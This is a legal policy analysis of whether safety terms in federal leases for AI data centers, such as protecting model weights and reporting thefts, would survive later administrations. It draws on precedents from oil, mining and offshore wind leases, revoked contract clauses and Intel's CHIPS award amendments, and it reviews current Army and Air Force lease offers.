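Lessees sometimes agree to follow rules that do not exist yet. Offshore oil companies have done so for decades, and one challenged the practice after the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster.

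In *Century Exploration New Orleans, LLC v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled against a lessee that sued for breach after the Interior Department changed how lessees had to calculate their worst possible oil spill. Century and a partner had paid about $23.2 million for the lease, which was in the Gulf of Mexico and took effect in August 2008. The department announced the change in June 2010, two months after the *Deepwater Horizon* explosion and the start of the spill that followed. The new method raised the size of the bond that Century had to post against the cost of a spill.

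The clause in Century's lease was nearly identical to the one in *Mobil*. Both made the lease subject to existing laws and to certain future regulations under the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, the main statute on offshore leasing. In *Mobil* the new requirement came from a separate statute, which the companies had not agreed to, so the government breached the leases by imposing it. In *Century* the court found that Interior had acted under the offshore leasing act, so the company had agreed to the change in advance and the government owed it nothing.

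Century asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that the decision would let the government freely add conditions to existing leases (Knauth, *Exploration Co. Asks High Court To Take Oil Lease Dispute*, 2014). The government replied that every federal offshore oil and gas lease includes current and future regulations under the act (Department of Justice, *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, 2015). The Court declined to take the case.

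The equivalent in an AI lease would be a promise to follow a named security standard "as revised from time to time". With that wording, the builder in the example would have to meet a stricter 2029 version at its own expense. If the lease named only the version in force in 2027, the Army would need the builder's consent or a new law to require the stricter one. Executive Order 14141, issued in 2025, did not settle which wording to use.

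The oil precedent applies only in part. The offshore leasing act expressly lets the Interior Secretary issue new conservation rules and apply them to existing leases, so a statute supported the lease clause. The statute on military leases, 10 U.S.C. 2667, is not a safety law and has no comparable program of rules for AI developers, so a clause on future AI standards would depend more on the lessee's agreement. A court would also read the clause closely, and a promise to follow new rules on "physical and cyber security" might not cover a rule on testing models before release.

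Every contract includes an implied duty of good faith, which limits how the government can use even a broad clause. The duty forbids either side from destroying the benefit the other bargained for. Century raised this argument and lost in the trial court. But in an earlier case from the savings and loan crisis, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling that Congress had breached the duty by taking away benefits investors had received under their contracts. Raising a bond requirement after a major oil spill is much easier to defend than that. A new AI standard that no commercial data center could meet, applied mainly to remove an unwelcome lessee, would be more like the savings and loan case.

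A clause on future standards also lets a later administration lower them. If a lease requires whatever NIST recommends at the time, NIST could shorten its recommendations in 2029 and weaken every such lease without an amendment. A drafter could prevent this by making the 2027 version a minimum that later versions can only add to. Lenders might object to financing a building whose future security costs nobody could estimate. The parties could address this by capping the yearly cost of new requirements.

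### Which court, and what it can order

If the Army canceled the builder's lease without a right to do so, the builder would probably want the site back but would more likely get money. Under the Tucker Act, large contract claims against the government go to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, which can award damages but generally cannot order an agency to honor a lease.

Compensation can fall well short of the loss. After the Supreme Court's ruling, Mobil received $78,257,565, according to Environmental Law Reporter (2000). That is about half of the $156 million the two companies paid in 1981, so Mobil apparently got back its 1981 payment nineteen years later, without interest. It did not recover its annual rent. Federal law generally allows interest on a claim against the government only if a contract or statute provides for it.

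Restitution would also suit a data center builder less well than it suited the oil companies, which had paid most of the price up front. A builder might pay a modest annual rent and spend billions on the buildings, so it would probably claim its construction costs or lost profits instead. Lost profits are hard to prove when a business has barely started.

The procedure depends partly on whether the Contract Disputes Act of 1978 applies, which governs most disputes between agencies and their suppliers. Under the Act, a company must first submit its claim to the agency's contracting officer and can then appeal, and a successful claim earns interest. The Act covers contracts in which an agency buys goods, services or construction work, or sells personal property (property other than land and buildings). A lease in which the government is the landlord is none of these, so the Act very probably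 does not cover an ordinary ground lease. In that case, the builder could sue directly in the Court of Federal Claims within six years, but would not earn interest under the Act.

An enhanced use lease could blur this distinction, because the lessee may pay its rent in services. The Army expects a share of the computing capacity at Fort Bliss and Dugway, so a lawyer might argue that the Army is partly buying computing. If a court agreed, it could dismiss the case of a builder that had not first taken its claim to the contracting officer. The Act does not cover power contracts in which the Tennessee Valley Authority sells electricity.

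A lessee sometimes has a better option in federal district court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the court can set aside an agency decision that breaks a statute or regulation, or that the agency cannot reasonably justify. A lessee that wins there would get its lease back instead of a payment. But it cannot use this route for a claim that is really about its contract, which courts determine by looking at where the right comes from and what the lessee is asking for. If the lessee's only complaint is that the Army ignored a clause in the lease, the case belongs in the Court of Federal Claims. If the Army skipped a step that a regulation requires before any cancellation, a district court can restore the lease.

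A company with both kinds of complaint may need two lawsuits. Century tried to bring both complaints in one case by also arguing that Interior had issued its new spill rules without following the right procedure. The Court of Federal Claims held that it had no jurisdiction over that part of the case.

### The Arctic oil leases

Leases in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in Alaska have been through more changes of government than most. In 2017 a Republican Congress ordered the Interior Department to hold oil and gas lease sales there. The department held the first sale on January 6, 2021, and on January 13 it signed seven ten-year leases, covering 365,775 acres, with the Alaska Industrial Development and Export Authority, a state corporation. President Biden ordered a halt on January 20, the day he took office.

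*Alaska Industrial Development and Export Authority v. U.S. Department of the Interior* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska, recounts what followed. Interior suspended the leases in June 2021 while it redid the environmental review. The state corporation sued, and in August 2023 the court upheld the suspension, stressing that it was temporary and limited. A month later Interior canceled all seven leases, arguing that they had been unlawful from the start rather than relying on a change of policy. It said the original review had not considered a smaller development, had neglected the effects on subsistence hunting and had not properly counted the greenhouse gases from burning the oil.

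On March 25, 2025, Judge Sharon Gleason ruled on narrow grounds that the cancellation was unlawful. The 2017 law required Interior to manage the program much as it managed leases in a nearby petroleum reserve. Under a regulation for that reserve, the government needs a court order to cancel a lease on land known to contain valuable oil or gas, and Interior had not obtained one. The Climate Litigation Database records that the court vacated the cancellation, and Newsday reported that the judge sent the matter back to the department.

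Gleason did not decide whether the environmental review was defective, or whether Interior had denied the lessee due process or should have given the lessee a chance to cure. The leases survived because of a rule about oil leases, so the ruling does not establish that a contract always outlasts a change of president. An AI lessee on an Army base could not count on a similar rule, because 10 U.S.C. 2667 does not require a court order before the Army ends a lease.

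The lessee also could not use its leases for almost four years after the suspension began. By the time it won, a president who supported drilling had returned to office and signed an order aimed at reversing the cancellation. Congress then passed a law in July 2025 that requires at least four more lease sales in the refuge within ten years, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Tracker*. In December 2025 President Trump signed a resolution that nullified the Biden administration's more restrictive plan for the area.

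### Mining leases near the Boundary Waters

Twin Metals, a company that wants to mine copper and nickel near the Boundary Waters wilderness in Minnesota, held two federal leases dating from 1966. The Obama administration refused to renew them in 2016. The first Trump administration reversed that decision and renewed them in 2019. In January 2022 the Biden administration canceled them, on the grounds that the renewal had used improper lease terms and an inadequate environmental review.

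As in the Arctic, the new administration argued that the lease was invalid because its predecessor had made a legal mistake. It did not claim a right to break a valid lease. The same argument is a serious risk for an AI lease signed under accelerated permitting. A later administration that disliked the project could search the file for a missing environmental study or an unauthorized term and cancel the lease on that basis. A lessee can reduce the risk by insisting on a complete review before it signs, though this delays construction.

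Twin Metals sued in a district court in Washington, D.C., which dismissed the case in September 2023. The judge treated the lease dispute as mainly a contract matter for the Court of Federal Claims. The Alaskan corporation did better because it could show that Interior had violated a regulation.

MPR News' *Walz executive order moves to block copper mining near the Boundary Waters* (2026) reports that Congress reversed a federal ban on mining across about 350 square miles in the area, and that Minnesota's governor responded four months later, in August, with a state order against copper-nickel mining. The federal ban was separate from the lease cancellation, so lifting it did not by itself restore the leases.

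In September, Minnesota canceled a state mineral lease with Twin Metals, which said it still held other mineral rights there (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Minnesota DNR cancels Twin Metals mineral lease for site south of Boundary Waters*). A state could also obstruct a project on a federal AI lease, because even if the federal government honored every term, the data center might still depend on state permits for its water or power.

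### Offshore wind

The second Trump administration has tried to stop offshore wind farms by halting work and, more recently, by paying lessees to give up their leases. In August 2025 it ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, a largely finished project off Rhode Island, and a district judge let construction resume a month later. On December 22 the Interior Department paused the leases of five projects under construction, including Revolution Wind, citing national security. All five developers sued, and by early February 2026 district judges had allowed work to restart at every site.

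The courts issued these rulings before full trials, but they did so within weeks, when a long delay could have ruined the projects. The rulings also show that citing national security in general terms does not always satisfy a judge. An AI lessee might not do as well, because the wind leases are in the open sea, while an AI data center on a military base could be next to troops and weapons, and courts tend to defer more to the military on how it runs its own installations.

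The administration turned to buyouts for projects that had not reached construction. In June 2026 it agreed to pay Invenergy $765 million to voluntarily give up four wind leases off New York, California and New England. In return, Invenergy was to invest in American oil and gas, according to Law360's *US Pays Energy Co. $765M To Give Up Offshore Wind Leases*. The Interior Department said the money would go to gas plants in five Midwestern states and to geothermal projects (DiGangi, 2026, *Trump administration buys out 4 more offshore wind leases for $765M*).

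By early July the buyouts had ended nine planned wind farms at a cost of $2.7 billion (Patteson, 2026, *Trump administration spending nearly $3 billion to kill offshore wind projects*). In August another company announced a $1.2 billion settlement covering projects off New York, California and Louisiana. That brought the total to almost $4 billion (McDermott, 2026, *Trump administration's latest buyback of offshore wind leases brings total to nearly $4 billion*).

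The buyouts suggest that a signed lease was worth a great deal even under a hostile administration, since the government would have had little reason to pay for leases it could end for free. The buyouts do not show what a court would have awarded, because both sides settled. The companies may also have settled because they doubted that this administration would ever approve their projects, which would have left the leases with little value to them except what they could get by selling them back.

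### Whose interests the lease protects

The wind and Arctic leases protected the lessees more than they advanced the policies behind them. The wind companies were paid, but the wind farms will not be built. The Arctic leases survived in court, but for four years the lessee could not explore for the oil that Congress had wanted.

The lessee owes its safety obligations to the government, so the government can release the lessee from them. If the administration in 2029 offered to delete the reporting and security terms from a lease signed in 2027, and the lessee accepted, neither side would be in breach or have a reason to sue. The administration might not need an amendment if it stopped enforcing the terms.

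Anyone other than the lessee would have trouble challenging a cancellation or rewrite. A town near the base, a rival developer or a group worried about theft of model weights is not a party to the lease, and courts seldom let outsiders sue to enforce a government contract unless the parties clearly intended to give them that right. The Fifth Amendment would not help them either, because the property at stake belongs to the lessee.

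Contract law makes it easier to weaken a safety obligation in a signed lease than to strengthen it. To impose stricter terms, a later administration would need the lessee's agreement, a lease clause on future standards or a new law, and it might have to pay the lessee.

Congress could make the obligation harder to remove by writing it into the statute that authorizes the lease. If 10 U.S.C. 2667 required every AI data center lease to include a security standard and a reporting duty, the Army would have no authority to amend a lease to remove them. A later administration would need a new act of Congress to drop the terms, although it could still enforce them halfheartedly.

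## Can a later administration simply stop enforcing a safety term?

A later administration can usually stop enforcing a safety term, and more easily than it can cancel the lease, because the right to enforce the term belongs to the government and the lessee will not object if it goes unused. Suppose the builder with the 2027 lease takes three weeks to report a theft of model weights instead of the required 72 hours. The Army could waive the breach in writing, agree with the builder to delete the reporting term, or file the late report and do nothing.

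The choice matters more to the next administration. Once the Army has deleted the term, it needs the builder's consent to put it back. If the Army only ignored the breach, the term is still in the lease, and new officials could enforce it against the next late report. They might even pursue the earlier breach, since the government generally has six years to sue over a broken contract. A cautious builder would therefore prefer a signed amendment to the Army simply not enforcing the term.

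The closest tests so far came in 2025, when the Trump administration had to decide how to handle employment clauses in purchasing contracts and the conditions on a large subsidy to the chipmaker Intel. The documents from both are public.

### Clauses that outlived their executive orders

President Johnson's Executive Order 11246 (1965) prohibited federal contractors from discriminating in employment and required them to take affirmative action. President Biden's Executive Order 14026 (April 2021) set a minimum wage for workers on federal contracts. Agencies put these requirements into contracts through standard clauses in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules. President Trump revoked the first order on January 21, 2025, and the second on March 14. By then many contractors had signed contracts containing the clauses, much as a builder might have signed a lease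 containing the security terms of Executive Order 14141.

The revocations did not delete the clauses. On February 18, Clark (2025) told civilian agencies in *CAAC Letter 2025-01 Supplement 1* to leave nine clauses, most of them about equal opportunity, out of new contracts. The letter left each agency to decide what to do about existing contracts.

The Department of Energy's *Supplemental Agency Guidance* (2025) required officials to modify any contract with six months or more left to run "at the next reasonable opportunity" to remove the clauses. If a contract had less time left and no planned extension, officials could leave the clauses in and notify the contractor that the government would no longer enforce them. The contractor then had to send the same notice to its subcontractors, so the release followed the same flow-down chain as the original duties.

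The Department of Homeland Security similarly told its contracting officers to "continue to forbear enforcement" of the conflicting clauses and to remove them when they next extended or modified a contract (DHS 2025). On March 4 the Defense Department directed its officers to "remove, replace, and not enforce" the equal-opportunity clauses, according to Mondaq's *Department of Defense Issues Affirmative Action Class Deviation*. Agencies could therefore stop enforcing the clauses before changing any contract, and the Energy Department never had to remove them from its shortest contracts.

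The minimum-wage clause involved more money. The Department of Labor announced that it was no longer enforcing the order or the regulation that implemented it, although it had not yet rescinded the regulation. Contractors still generally had to follow the clause until a contracting officer modified the contract, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. In *Trump Executive Order Affects Federal Contractor Minimum Wage*, Foley & Lardner put the contractual minimum at $17.75 an hour, but expected that the Labor Department would not enforce it and that an older order's minimum of $13.30 would apply instead. A contractor that cut pay to that level would breach the clause and save about $9,300 a year on each full-time worker.

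It is unclear how many older contracts still contain the wage clause. The General Services Administration's new model text for labor clauses, adopted in October, did not address the revoked wage order (GSA 2025).

Clark's letter left in place the clauses on veterans and on workers with disabilities, because those rest on statutes. The same officials administered these clauses and the equal-opportunity clauses, which were often in the same contracts. Officials evidently did not think a president's order was enough to remove the statutory clauses, though their survival does not prove that anyone enforced them vigorously.

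An unwanted safety term might stay in a ground lease longer than in a purchasing contract, because agencies modify purchasing contracts often, while a lease may go many years without an amendment. The purchasing rules also do not cover ordinary ground leases, but this is a small obstacle because an agency can write separate instructions for them. GSA did this for a newer clause, 52.222-90, by referring staff to a separate letter on "outleases", in which the government is the landlord.

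### How Intel's conditions changed

Intel's case involved a single negotiated agreement, so it is closer to a lease. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, the Commerce Department subsidizes semiconductor factories in the United States. In November 2024 it agreed to give Intel up to $7.865 billion for six projects, paid as Intel reached milestones. On August 27, 2025, the two sides amended the agreement. The department released the remaining $5.695 billion at once and dropped most of the conditions, and Intel gave the government shares and the right to buy more. The table draws on Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a securities filing that includes the signed amendment.

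| Condition in the 2024 agreement | After the amendment |
|---|---|
| Reach a milestone before each payment | Removed |
| Share a project's cash flow above a set threshold | Removed |
| Follow workforce policies | Removed, except where a law requires them |
| Submit the reports listed in an annex | Removed |
| Repay money if a project is not complete by a set date | Kept, with a new definition of "complete" |
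| Limit new chipmaking capacity in certain foreign countries | Kept |
| Limit joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities | Kept |
| Do not spend the award on dividends or share buybacks | Kept |

Congress made the repayment condition mandatory. Under the U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives*, the Secretary of Commerce "shall progressively recover" up to the full award if a project misses its target dates. The Secretary can waive repayment for a delay only after formally determining that the company could not have foreseen or controlled the cause, and must notify Congress.

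When the deal was announced on August 22, Intel said the deal would eliminate the claw-back on the $2.2 billion it had already received. The amendment signed five days later kept the claw-back but redefined completion. A project now counts as complete once Intel has spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs across all six projects. Intel had already spent that much. The Commerce Department therefore treated every project as complete on the day of the amendment and stopped requiring progress reports on the deleted milestones, according to *Semiconductors* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

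On that reading, nothing was late, so the Secretary had no delay to waive. Intel could leave a factory half built without missing its completion date. This was possible because the statute requires target dates but does not define completion. An AI statute could have the same gap. If Congress required lessees to "protect" model weights and left the definition to the Army, a later administration could amend the lease so that buying an approved security system counted as protection, even if the lessee never turned it on.

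The amendment cites as its authority the clause in the original agreement that allows amendments. It describes the changes as partial consideration for the shares, meaning part of what the government gave in exchange for them. The original award was an "other transaction", a flexible agreement exempt from many of the ordinary rules for contracts and grants. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the CHIPS Act Fell Short of Its Strategic Promise* says the government apparently used the same authority to buy the stake. GAO valued the stake at $8.9 billion at the time of the deal and about $44.6 billion in July 2026, though the shares also cover money from a second chip program.

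The department's authority to take the shares is in dispute. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued the company's directors, its chief executive and the Commerce Secretary in March 2026, according to The D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026). The Commerce Department moved the case to federal court in April. Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reports that Paisner called the deal "extortionary". He objects that Intel gave up too much, not that the public lost its milestones. He can sue because a shareholder has a financial stake in what the company gave away, but a taxpayer who wanted the factories finished on time would have no comparable claim.

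The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* welcomed the suit, saying shareholders were doing what Congress seemed unable to do. It counted about 30 deals between the administration and companies.

Intel's deal was unusually large, but the Commerce Department renegotiated other awards too. GAO found that the department amended the awards of 14 companies between January 2025 and April 2026. Nine companies agreed to changes in their workforce terms, including the removal of childcare requirements. Another company got two more years to finish two projects so that it could add a third elsewhere. Some of these changes may have been sensible. A lease that lasts for decades will also need amendments, and no rule can permit the sensible ones while blocking all the others.

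### The rule against giving rights away

The Constitution gives Congress the power to dispose of federal property, which includes the government's contract rights. GAO (1997) concluded that, without statutory authority, an official cannot waive a contractual right that has accrued to the government, or amend a contract to the government's detriment, unless the government receives adequate consideration or some other compensating benefit.

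The opinion arose from GSA's 1987 sale of the Custom House in Boston to the city on credit. The city defaulted in 1991, owing more than $13 million. In January 1996, after almost five years of negotiation, GSA let the city settle the debt for about $6.1 million. GSA's inspector general thought this was unlawful. GAO agreed that the statute GSA relied on did not allow it to accept less than the full debt without getting something in return, but did not rule on the Boston sale itself. GSA had interpreted the statute as allowing such settlements since 1955, and the White House budget office agreed with GSA.

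The rule did not protect the $7 million. GAO's opinion came almost two years after the settlement, and it was only advice because Congress had by then transferred GAO's power to settle claims to the budget office. GAO ended the opinion by suggesting that GSA ask the Attorney General.

The government has won in court by arguing that an official had no authority to waive its rights. In *Royal Indemnity Co. v. United States*, a 1941 case that GAO cites, a tax collector had released a bond without collecting the interest due. The Supreme Court let the government recover the interest from the insurer because the collector had no power to give it up. A later administration could use the same argument against an AI lessee that relied on an unauthorized waiver.

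How far the rule would protect a safety term depends on what the agency does with it:

- **Forgiving money already owed.** This is where the rule is strictest. If the builder owed $5 million for a late report, the Army could not simply cancel the debt. When GAO wrote, agencies could compromise claims of up to $100,000 themselves and generally needed the Justice Department's approval above that. But the Attorney General serves the same president.
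- **Deleting the term.** The Army would need something in return, such as higher rent or more computing capacity. It is hard to put a price on a reporting duty, so a court would probably not second-guess a modest one.
- **Doing nothing.** An agency that never sends a notice of default has not signed anything away, and the rule hardly applies.

Internal procedures can also limit amendments. The Federal Circuit's *Texas Instruments Inc. v. United States* (1991) describes a Defense Department rule that sent certain contract actions above $250,000 to a review board. The contracting officer went ahead without the board's report, and an administrative tribunal found that she was not free to do so. A lease could similarly require a senior official to approve any change to its safety terms. That would stop a base commander from quietly deleting a term, but it would not prevent a deletion that the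 White House wanted.

In the examples here, these constraints have rarely stopped an administration that wanted to be lenient. They mostly make leniency harder or preserve an argument for later. For a safety term to work in the meantime, the agency would have to give someone else the power to enforce it.

### A duty to enforce, written into statute

A statute that put safety terms into every AI lease could also require the Army to act on breaches. The CHIPS Act comes close to this for chip subsidies, through mandatory recovery of money and notices to Congress. The Intel amendment relied on a missing definition, which a drafter could supply, but it is harder to write a statute that stops an agency from ignoring its legal duties.

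For example, in the same chip program, Congress required the Commerce Department to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center together with the Defense Department. In August 2025, the Commerce Department canceled the $7.4 billion award to the nonprofit running the center after concluding that the nonprofit's creation was unlawful. The Commerce Department published a new charter in April 2026, but its officials told GAO the next month that they had not yet engaged with the Defense Department about it. GAO's involvement ended after it recommended that the Commerce Department write a plan with a timeline and the department agreed.

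Outsiders would struggle to get a court to order enforcement. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners sued to make the Food and Drug Administration act against the unapproved use of drugs for lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce, though Congress can change this by giving the agency clear instructions. A plaintiff also needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), two states lacked standing to demand more immigration arrests, even though they could point to costs and the statute used the mandatory word "shall".

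Congress could instead let private parties sue the lessee directly, as the Clean Water Act lets people sue polluters. Plaintiffs could ask for an order to fix the security failure, and perhaps for penalties payable to the Treasury. Standing would still be the main obstacle. Someone who fishes in a polluted river has an obvious injury, but it is much harder to identify who is injured when a developer fails to report a theft of model weights that nobody has yet misused. The best plaintiff might be another tenant in the same building whose own models the builder had left exposed, but that tenant might prefer to settle privately because a lawsuit would publicize the problem.

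### Giving outsiders rights in the contract

The parties to a lease can name a third-party beneficiary, someone who has not signed the lease but can enforce a promise in it. For example, the lease could let a university security center inspect the servers and sue the builder for refusing access. The center could ask the court to order the builder to let it in. It would have trouble proving damages, but it would not need a large award to make the suit worthwhile.

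A contract would have to say explicitly that outsiders can enforce its safety terms. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), county clinics sued drug companies for charging them more than the companies' pricing agreements with the government allowed. The Supreme Court rejected the suit because the agreements only repeated what a statute required, and Congress had left enforcement to the government. Putting an AI lease's safety term in a statute makes it harder for an agency to delete, but it may weaken an outsider's claim under the lease unless Congress also says that outsiders can sue.

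The government and the builder could also amend the lease to remove the beneficiary's rights, because parties to a contract usually keep that power until the beneficiary has relied on the promise or sued. To prevent this, the lease would need to require the beneficiary's consent to any such amendment. Even then, a federal judge might find that the university center had no concrete injury of its own. The Army would also need to be sure that it had the authority to give a private body a veto over the terms of its land leases.

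A state has fewer of these problems if it signs its own agreement with the builder. It could offer water, permits or tax relief in exchange for theft reports and inspections. If the builder broke the agreement, the state could sue for damages, withdraw the benefits or ask a court to order compliance. A president could not waive the state's rights, and the state would have standing as a party to the contract. Of the arrangements compared here, this is probably the hardest for a new federal administration to undo.

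An agreement with the state has its own weaknesses. The state might want the jobs and taxes more than the reports, and a new governor could be as lenient as a new president. State inspectors may have no right to enter a military base without the Army's cooperation. The agreement would also need a flow-down clause to bind the frontier developer. Congress could override state duties on AI developers, and the builder would then argue that the new law covered its contract too.

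A private utility or cooperative could include similar terms in its supply contract and sue for breach. But its main interest is selling electricity, and enforcing the terms would mean giving up a very large customer over a matter that did not affect the grid. The president could still influence enforcement by a federal utility such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, because the president appoints its board.

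### False compliance certificates

The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its loss, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly lies to it about money. Private people can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of what they recover. Doran and colleagues warn developers on federal land that inaccurate compliance certifications can make them liable under this law and get them suspended or debarred from federal contracts. If a lease required the builder to certify each year that it met the security standard, an engineer who knew the certificate was false could sue without waiting for the Army to act.

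The engineer would first have trouble finding a false claim, because the law mainly covers demands for payment from the government, and a lessee pays rent to the government. The law also covers lying to avoid paying something owed, so the engineer could argue that the builder did that. This argument works best if the lease sets a definite payment for the breach, since the possibility that the Army would have asked for damages is probably not enough. A certificate connected to computing or electricity that the Army buys from the site would fit the law better.

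The lie must also be material, meaning that it could influence the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government pays in full while knowing of a violation, this is very strong evidence that the violation was not material. That would seriously weaken a suit over a safety term that an administration had openly stopped enforcing. If the Army had sent the builder a notice like the Department of Energy's, the builder would cite it to argue that the violation was not material.

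Executive Order 14173, which ended the affirmative-action requirement, directs agencies to have contractors agree that their compliance with anti-discrimination law is material to payment. An AI lease could include a similar clause about its security standard. The clause would help but might not decide the case, because courts would still look at how the government had behaved.

The government can also end a private suit by taking over the case and asking for dismissal, which a judge will almost always grant under *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023). In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that the provisions for private suits were unconstitutional, although appeals courts elsewhere had upheld them.

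The law is more useful against a company that hides a breach from an administration that would have objected, or one that lies under a lenient administration and can still be sued under a later one. In some cases, a suit can be filed up to ten years after the violation. A builder that signed a false certificate in 2030 could still be sued for it under the president who takes office in 2037, and an executive deciding whether to sign would have to consider that.

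### Lenders and insurers

Banks and insurers could hold a builder to safety and security requirements without permission from the White House. A bank that finances a data center will normally require the builder to comply with its lease. If the builder breaks a safety term, the bank could declare a default on the loan, demand early repayment and sue for it. An insurer could make a security standard a condition of coverage and refuse to pay for a theft if the builder had ignored the standard.

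A bank that lends to the builder worries about a breach of the lease mainly because the government might terminate the lease and destroy the bank's security. Once the government has stopped enforcing the safety term, that risk is small, and calling in a multibillion-dollar loan would hurt the bank more than the breach does. Banks often insist on approving lease amendments, but they would have little reason to veto one that removed a burden from the builder. They might ask for such an amendment, or ask the Army for a signed statement that the builder is not in default. That statement would make it harder for a later administration to revive the old breach.

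An insurer has a better reason to keep checking, because a break-in could cost it money regardless of the government's position. If its policy covered the builder for stolen customer data or a ruined training run, the insurer would care about locks, access records and encryption, but only as far as the policy's coverage extended. If stolen weights later helped someone attack a hospital, most of the harm would fall on people the policy did not cover, and the insurer would not have considered that harm when it set its premiums and planned its inspections.

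## What do the leases now on offer let the government do, and to whom?

How easily the government could end an AI data center lease depends on which agency manages the land. The military can by default revoke a lease at will, but it has usually given up that power in long leases so that the lessee could borrow. The Energy Department's offer at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, would let the department terminate a lease over security risks or foreign influence. The Interior Department generally has to give the lessee notice and time to comply before it can end a lease. The Army and Air Force notices and the Oak Ridge request contain nothing about model weights or evaluations. The companies likely to sign mostly build or finance data centers rather than train models.

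### Revocation at will on military land

Congress wrote the statute on military leases, 10 U.S.C. 2667, so that the services could take their land back. Under paragraph (b)(3), a lease "shall permit the Secretary to revoke the lease at any time" unless the Secretary decides that omitting this power will promote the national defense or be in the public interest. "The Secretary" usually means the head of the military department that controls the land, such as the Secretary of the Army. The Secretary must make a similar decision before signing any lease for more than five years.

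A lease with this clause would put the Army in a strong position in a dispute about safety. If the developer renting the building refused to let government evaluators test a model, the Army could end the lease without showing that anybody had broken a promise, even if the lease had no safety term. The builder could argue that the Army had acted in bad faith, but that is hard to prove against an agency using an express right.

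Banks object to the clause for the same reason. The builder does not own the land, so the main security it can offer for a construction loan is the lease and the buildings. If the Army revoked the lease in the fourth year of a 20-year loan, the bank would lose that security. An ordinary default clause worries a bank less because the bank can pay the missing rent or fix the breach itself, which it cannot do if the Army revokes the lease at will, without any breach.

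Lenders to projects on leased land usually also ask the landlord to promise them a copy of every default notice, extra time to cure the default, and a new lease with the lender or a replacement tenant if the old one ends early. A lease can include both these protections and a safety term, but the protections can delay the term's enforcement. If the builder has 30 days to secure an exposed server and the lender then has another 60, model weights could stay exposed for three months before the Army could terminate the lease.

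The services have mostly left the power to revoke at any time out of their leases, as lenders wanted. GAO's *Defense Infrastructure* (2011) examined nine enhanced use leases and found that seven, the only ones longer than five years, did not include this power. Some officials told GAO that commercial lenders would not finance a project that the government might end before they had recovered their money. Six of the seven leases stated that omitting the power served defense or the public interest, and the seventh did not address this. The services had no analysis on file to support any of the seven decisions.

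The missing paperwork could matter if a later administration wanted the land back. In *G.L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), the Court of Claims read a termination clause into a military housing contract that did not contain one, because purchasing regulations required it. The government could argue by analogy that a military lease is revocable unless the Secretary actually made the decision that Congress required. Courts have mainly applied *Christian* to purchasing contracts, so the argument might well fail for a ground lease, especially one that records the decision in its text. A careful lender would still ask for the Secretary's signed reasons before releasing money.

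Without the clause, the military can find it hard to recover even an empty building. In 2001 the Army leased three large, deteriorated buildings at Fort Sam Houston in Texas to a developer for 50 years. The developer renovated two. When the Army later needed offices, local officials considered taking back the third. They told GAO that the Army would most likely not try, because ending the lease early could be very costly. The Army was converting an old barracks instead.

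A lease in San Diego lets the Navy terminate if the federal government needs the property or if the lessee's use is inconsistent with federal program purposes, but the Navy cannot revoke the lease at will. An AI lease could similarly let the Army terminate only after a written finding that work at the site posed a serious security risk. Lenders would still dislike the clause, but they could negotiate over which facts would justify such a finding.

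The military can also terminate a lease for default, even if it has not kept the power to revoke. At Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico, a lessee signed a 50-year lease in 2005, then paid no rent and built nothing. The Air Force took about five years to act, terminating the lease in December 2010, although such a breach is much easier to prove than poor protection of model weights.

### The Army and Air Force offers

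The U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (January 2026) invited proposals for 50-year leases at four bases, including Fort Bliss and Dugway. The Army attached a sample lease and warned that "substantive lease terms and clauses are not subject to further negotiation". Bidders accepted the terms by submitting a proposal.

The notice does not say whether the sample lease lets the government revoke it at any time. The services have usually dropped that power for long projects that a private company has to finance, and the Army requires these projects to be viable without any Army contribution. The sample lease therefore probably omits or narrows the power, though this is an inference from the older leases that GAO studied.

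Because the Army writes the sample lease, it could impose a safety obligation on every bidder at once. It could also have proposed one after choosing Carlyle and CyrusOne, since it reserved the right to change or supplement the terms of its request at any time. CoStar's *Pentagon's real estate mission* reported that negotiations were continuing after the selections, despite the warning in the notice. But a company that priced its offer without the obligation would have good reason to resist it or ask for lower rent.

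The Army's offer already includes two terms that matter for safety. One required bidders to submit a plan for handling cyber, physical, supply-chain and other security risks, according to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*. A good plan would protect model weights along with everything else on the servers, but the requirement as reported does not specifically mention weights, so a bidder might concentrate on fences, guards and the origin of its equipment.

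The lessee must also comply with all applicable laws and regulations "as they may be amended from time to time". This clause would further weaken any claim by the builder for the cost of complying with a later nationwide security law, but it does not cover an executive order that only directs agencies.

The Air Force has left more of its lease terms open. Its October 2025 notice sets out no termination terms and describes the companies it would choose as "potential lessees", who would then negotiate a lease. In those talks, the Air Force could propose a duty to protect model weights, because 10 U.S.C. 2667 lets the Secretary lease land on terms he or she considers will promote the national defense or be in the public interest. A duty to guard a powerful model against foreign spies easily fits that description, and a duty to let the government test the model probably does too.

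It is unclear whether bidders would accept such duties. At Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee, none of the potential lessees planned to submit a proposal by the May 29 deadline, according to Miller's *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*. The base's announcement cites the companies' responses in a selection process that covered several bases, but doesn't give their reasons. Safety terms are unlikely to have been the problem, since the Air Force had not publicly asked for any. But the Air Force has little room to add demanding terms if it cannot attract a bidder on the present ones.

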